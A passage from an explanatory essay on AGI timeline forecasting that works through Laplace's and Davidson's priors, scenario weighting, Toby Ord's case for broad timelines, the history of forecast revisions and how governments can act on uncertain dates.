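Existing projects could supply parts of the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues can repeat their test whenever researchers offer an unpublished paper, and they plan to run it with newer models. The test would be more informative if a few researchers new to the topic worked under the same six-day limit. Andon Labs could open a second café with a human manager and the same starting money, although it would take many pairs of cafés to separate skill from luck. If an AI-run shop made a profit against human competitors, Wiblin would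 treat that as strong evidence that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

Companies could also do the reverse and remove people from the work. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, measures automation by how far output would fall if people stopped working. In farming it would fall by 100%, as it always would have, because no tractor or harvester runs a farm alone. She uses "adequacy" for the point where machines can barely keep going without people. AI has arguably reached adequacy in managing a café, since Mona keeps the place open, but not in running one, since people still make the coffee. Repeating the measurement every year in many kinds of work would show how quickly the loss of output shrinks after adequacy.

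Only AI companies can run the cheapest test, which is to compare a model from before its training on checkable problems with the same model afterwards and see how much better it has become at messy work. If the improvement is large, more of the same training might be enough for most jobs. If it is small, AI could become superhuman at programming and remain mediocre at running a shop. Wiblin suspects that the companies have run such experiments but knows of none that they have published.

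## Combining the evidence into a range of dates

Forecasters have to make estimates before all the experiments that might settle their disagreements are done. They can start with a rough estimate, adjust it for what they know about AI, and revise it when new evidence arrives.

### A starting estimate from 70 years without success

The simplest estimate is based only on how long researchers have tried to build AGI without succeeding. Most people date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so researchers have been trying for about 70 years.

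The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days and wants to know the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the daily chance is fixed but unknown, and that every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely at the start. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), as if the person had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

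For AGI, each year counts as an attempt. One imaginary success and one imaginary failure on top of 70 real failures make one success in 72 attempts, so the chance for the next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If that year fails too, the chance for the following year is 1/73, and so on. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 88%

which leaves 12% for AGI within ten years. The chance reaches 50% after 71 more years, in 2097.

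Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out the rule's main flaw. Before any attempts, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, and nobody in 1956 had good reason to think AGI was that easy. Davidson replaces the 50% with a figure based on comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the first-year chance is 1/X, the chance of AGI in the next k years, after n years of failure, is

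k ÷ (n + X + k − 1)

The table applies this formula to the ten years from the end of 2026.

| Assumed chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 300 (Davidson's central value) | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Calendar years may be a poor way to count attempts at building AGI, because AI research now involves far more people and computers than it did in 1960. Davidson also tried counting an attempt as each 1% increase in total research time, or in the compute used for the largest systems. In 2021, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using research time and 15% using compute. He combined the three, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

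A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI research never had a clear "first trial", so the probability of success on that trial means nothing. Davidson replies that the trials are only a convenient way to build a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take. This answers the mathematical objection, but choosing the distribution still takes a lot of guesswork.

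The method shows that 70 years of failure to build AGI are weak evidence that it is far away. People who give AGI a very low chance of arriving in the next decade must mostly have thought from the start that it would take centuries.

A bigger weakness of these estimates today is that they ignore what AI can already do. Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears each year only how much research people have done and whether AGI exists. That person would give the same forecast whether AI still lost at chess or had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* contrasts this approach with forecasts that consider how AI works, such as Cotra's earlier forecast, which compares AI with the human brain.

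Forecasters can add direct evidence with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose someone thinks that today's AI abilities are 20 times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Laplace's 12% then becomes 74%, and the 2.6% from Davidson's central value becomes 35%. If the factor is 100, the results are 93% and 73%.

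The starting estimate matters less as the evidence gets stronger. However, nobody can measure the factor by which the evidence should change the odds, and it's easy to exaggerate. Benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenue all partly reflect the same improvement in the same models, so a forecaster who multiplies by a separate factor for each will count that improvement three times.

### Mixing scenarios

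Many people find it easier to describe a few ways the future could go than to choose one factor for all the evidence. They estimate the chance of AGI in each scenario, decide how likely each scenario is, and take the weighted average. In this invented example, Anna and Ben use the same definition of AGI and agree about what would happen in each scenario.

| Scenario | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Anna's weight | Ben's weight |
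|---|---|---|---|
| AI research feeds on itself | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Present trends merely continue | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Today's methods lack something essential | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| **Overall chance** | | **49%** | **35%** |

Anna's result is 0.40 × 80% + 0.35 × 40% + 0.25 × 10% = 48.5%.

Anna and Ben may accept all the same facts. Both believe that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and both know that an AI manager ran a café badly. Anna expects faster research to fix the weaknesses that the café exposed, while Ben suspects that research alone can't fix them. Ben therefore gives 20 points more weight than Anna to a missing ingredient, and Anna gives those points to self-improving research instead. This difference accounts for the whole 14-point gap between their forecasts.

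To get a range of dates, they repeat the calculation for other years.

| By the end of | Research feeds on itself | Trends continue | Something is missing | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35% | 5% | 1% | 16% | 9% |
| 2030 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 49% | 35% |
| 2035 | 92% | 60% | 25% | 64% | 51% |
| 2040 | 95% | 70% | 40% | 73% | 62% |
| 2060 | 98% | 85% | 70% | 86% | 81% |

Anna's median is 2031 and Ben's is 2035. Both think AGI could plausibly arrive next year, and each gives at least a 13% chance that it won't arrive before 2061. A common mistake is to consider only the likeliest scenario. If Anna did this, she would report an 80% chance of AGI by 2030, when her estimate across all scenarios is 49%.

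Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that all their scenarios are wrong. In August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project each weighted three ways of forecasting when the automated coder will arrive, then adjusted the result by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of this happening by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Eli Lifland also moved his date later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone. He now thinks his own forecast of 2030 was closer.

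Their final forecasts, published by Lifland and colleagues, show how far apart people can end up with a shared model:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agree on how soon the automated coder could arrive, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, mainly because they disagree about how likely an unexpected obstacle is.

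### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread their forecast over decades instead of joining a "short timelines" or "long timelines" camp. He forecasts when there will be AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. According to Wiblin, Ord still gave 2038 in August but couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

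His first argument is that well-informed people disagree. Anyone who gives a narrow range of dates has to believe that equally capable colleagues are very unlikely to have a better view than their own, even though an equally capable colleague should have the better view about half the time.

Second, even the best-known forecasters give wide ranges. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for an AI that outperforms top human experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord thinks a politician who understood this forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when such an AI will arrive, and that this would be a better summary than "four years".

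Ord also warns against two misuses of a wide range. One is picking a convenient date because experts consider it possible, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt. The other is waiting for certainty, which probably won't come until it is too late to prepare.

The argument from disagreement is strongest when the experts are equally reliable and have seen the same evidence. These conditions are not fully met here, since some groups have predicted recent progress much better than others and a few of the forecasts Ord cites date from 2023. Widening a range also usually lowers the probability given to the next few years, so it is not a neutral way to express modesty. Ord's estimate of about a 20% chance within five years is a substantive claim that needs its own defence.

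When *Broad Timelines* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that nobody could tell when AI had become able to take over the world. Ord replied that an exact milestone, such as automating 99% of remote jobs, would need a second forecast to connect it to the danger people want to prepare for. The milestone would also depend heavily on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep doing for legal reasons.

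A more important objection comes from a reader who agrees that the range should be wide but thinks most people working on AI risk should still plan for early dates, because their work matters more if AGI comes soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI comes early, and that a month of work does five times as much good if it does. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit from the early case and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units from the late case, so the early case deserves more of the effort even though it is less likely.

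Ord accepts some of this but thinks people undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence. If AI has a one-in-five chance of transforming the world before then, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, and it may still be the best thing its author could do. His argument is weaker for the reader who raised the objection, who gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

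### How the dates have swung since 2025

Forecasts moved earlier at the start of 2025, later in the second half of the year, and earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours attributes the first shift to OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, which could solve problems that earlier models could not. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The Metaculus forecast at that time was July 2031.

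A year later, the forecast was November 2033. Models trained on mathematics and programming still struggled to book a flight, although people had hoped this training would make them better at everything. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seemed to come from letting them think for longer, and companies didn't have enough chips to increase thinking time that much again. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates one to two years later after correcting its first forecasting model, which had left out how much harder research becomes as the easy ideas run out.

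Then AI agents became useful for real programming, and dates moved earlier again. Wiblin had just recorded an explanation of why everyone's forecasts were moving later, and he says it may be the worst-timed thing he has published. The FutureSearch tracker shows the same reversal. During 2025, only Todd had moved his date earlier.

The longest public records belong to two members of the AI Futures Project and appear in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The table gives the two members' medians for AGI, which they now define as top-expert-dominating AI. The April 2026 figures come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

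| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues were giving this milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

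News reports made the 2025 swing in forecasts look larger than it was. In January 2026, several newspapers compared the year the group had considered most likely, 2027, with the median from its new model. These two figures would have differed even if nobody had changed their mind. Some newspapers also presented a model run with Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by less than three years since the *AI 2027* scenario came out.

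### Why predictable revisions are a sign of a mistake

Suppose researchers plan to test whether AI is catching up with people on messy work. Ben thinks there is a 60% chance of a positive result if AI speeds up AI research, 40% if trends continue, and 10% if something essential is missing. He can work out in advance how each result would change his forecast.

If the result is positive, he multiplies his three weights by those chances, which gives 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12, 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14 and 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045. These add up to 0.305, his overall chance of a positive result. He then divides each product by 0.305 to get new weights of 39%, 46% and 15%.

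| Result of the test | How likely Ben thinks it is | His new chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is catching up | 30.5% | 51% |
| AI is not catching up | 69.5% | 27% |

The average of 51% and 27%, weighted by how likely each result is, is 34.5%, the same as his current forecast. The result will change his forecast, but he can't expect the change to be up or down on average. If he expected a rise on average, his current forecast would be too low, and he should raise it before the test.

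FutureSearch's rule that good forecasters can't predict the direction of their next revision is therefore slightly too strong. Ben can be about 70% sure his next revision will be downward. The likely fall is small and the less likely rise is large, so they cancel out on average.

A forecast can also drift slowly towards later dates just because time passes without AGI, and this is normal. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without it, 40 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before 2031, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 drops to 44%, even with no other bad news.

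A long run of revisions towards earlier dates is more suspicious. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. He may have been reacting too slowly, or AI may have kept surprising him. His next two revisions, also in 2025, added four years.

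### Telling new evidence from a change of mood

Lifland's notes on his revisions contain examples of both. In July 2022 he moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's scores on two benchmarks. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Their opinions may have contained some information, but he could not point to anything new that AI had done.

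A revised forecast is more trustworthy when the forecaster can name the expectation that failed, because readers can then decide whether that error should change their own forecasts. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that he had expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, but it now looks about 20 times longer.

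Evidence can also lower the chance of reaching a milestone by an early date while raising the chance of reaching it by a later one. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was little more than two. He then lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. But steady progress also made the long-term trend look more reliable, and he saw a reasonable case for raising his estimate of the chance that it happens by 2033, although he didn't think this outweighed the disappointing news.

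People who revise their forecasts for good reasons can still overreact. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours now looks closer to her original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in between.

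It helps to check a change of opinion against a measurement chosen beforehand. While Metaculus users moved their date back by more than two years in 2025, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at its new, faster rate. Lifland and Kokotajlo can compare each year with the numbers in *AI 2027*. But such measurements miss whatever nobody thought to include. The index couldn't clearly show that skill at mathematics had failed to carry over to everyday errands, which was a real reason for later dates.

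Other people's revised forecasts add little evidence if they respond to news that a forecaster has already taken into account. Someone who has already allowed for a product launch, for example, should barely change their estimate again when others revise theirs because of the same launch.

### Acting on a wide range

Many decisions don't require an exact forecast. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now to prevent a $10 billion loss that would occur if AGI arrived by 2030. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%, so Anna, who puts it at 49%, and Ben, who puts it at 35%, would both approve it. They would disagree only if prevention cost between about $3.5 billion and $4.9 billion.

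Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest in their RAND report that governments ask how to prepare for several possible futures, rather than when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already work this way when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

Some preparations are useful whatever the date, such as hiring officials who can test AI systems and setting up forums where countries can negotiate. Others make sense only on certain assumptions. The case for strict safety rules in the near term depends on AGI possibly being close, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on workers having time to adjust. RAND advises stating these assumptions openly and deciding in advance when to review them.

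The right moment to act also depends on the problem:

- **Security.** Governments should respond to what a system can do in the laboratory. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it.
- **Research and training.** Support should continue whatever the forecasts, because researchers take years to train and projects take years to finish.
- **Jobs.** Extra help for workers can wait until job losses appear in the data, but the laws and funds behind it take years to set up and have to exist beforehand.

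Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage useful research. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. People can also use a possible catastrophe to justify almost any expense, so they still need to compare each measure's cost with the harm it would prevent.

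Their report suggests, as two examples, that governments planning for a late AGI should reassess if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The authors don't want either event to trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, such as professional exams, with little effect on policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

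Both triggers may be close. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led more than a quarter of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Leading the work isn't the same as automating it, and outsiders can't easily check the figure, so a government that relies on this trigger needs access to company data.

The software trigger also needs a more exact definition. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will pass two working weeks in about May 2027 at a 50% success rate, but not until early 2028 at 80%. A government should therefore decide in advance which success rate and kind of project to use, and who will check the result. It should also review the evidence more than once a year, because at that pace time horizons grow tenfold in a year.
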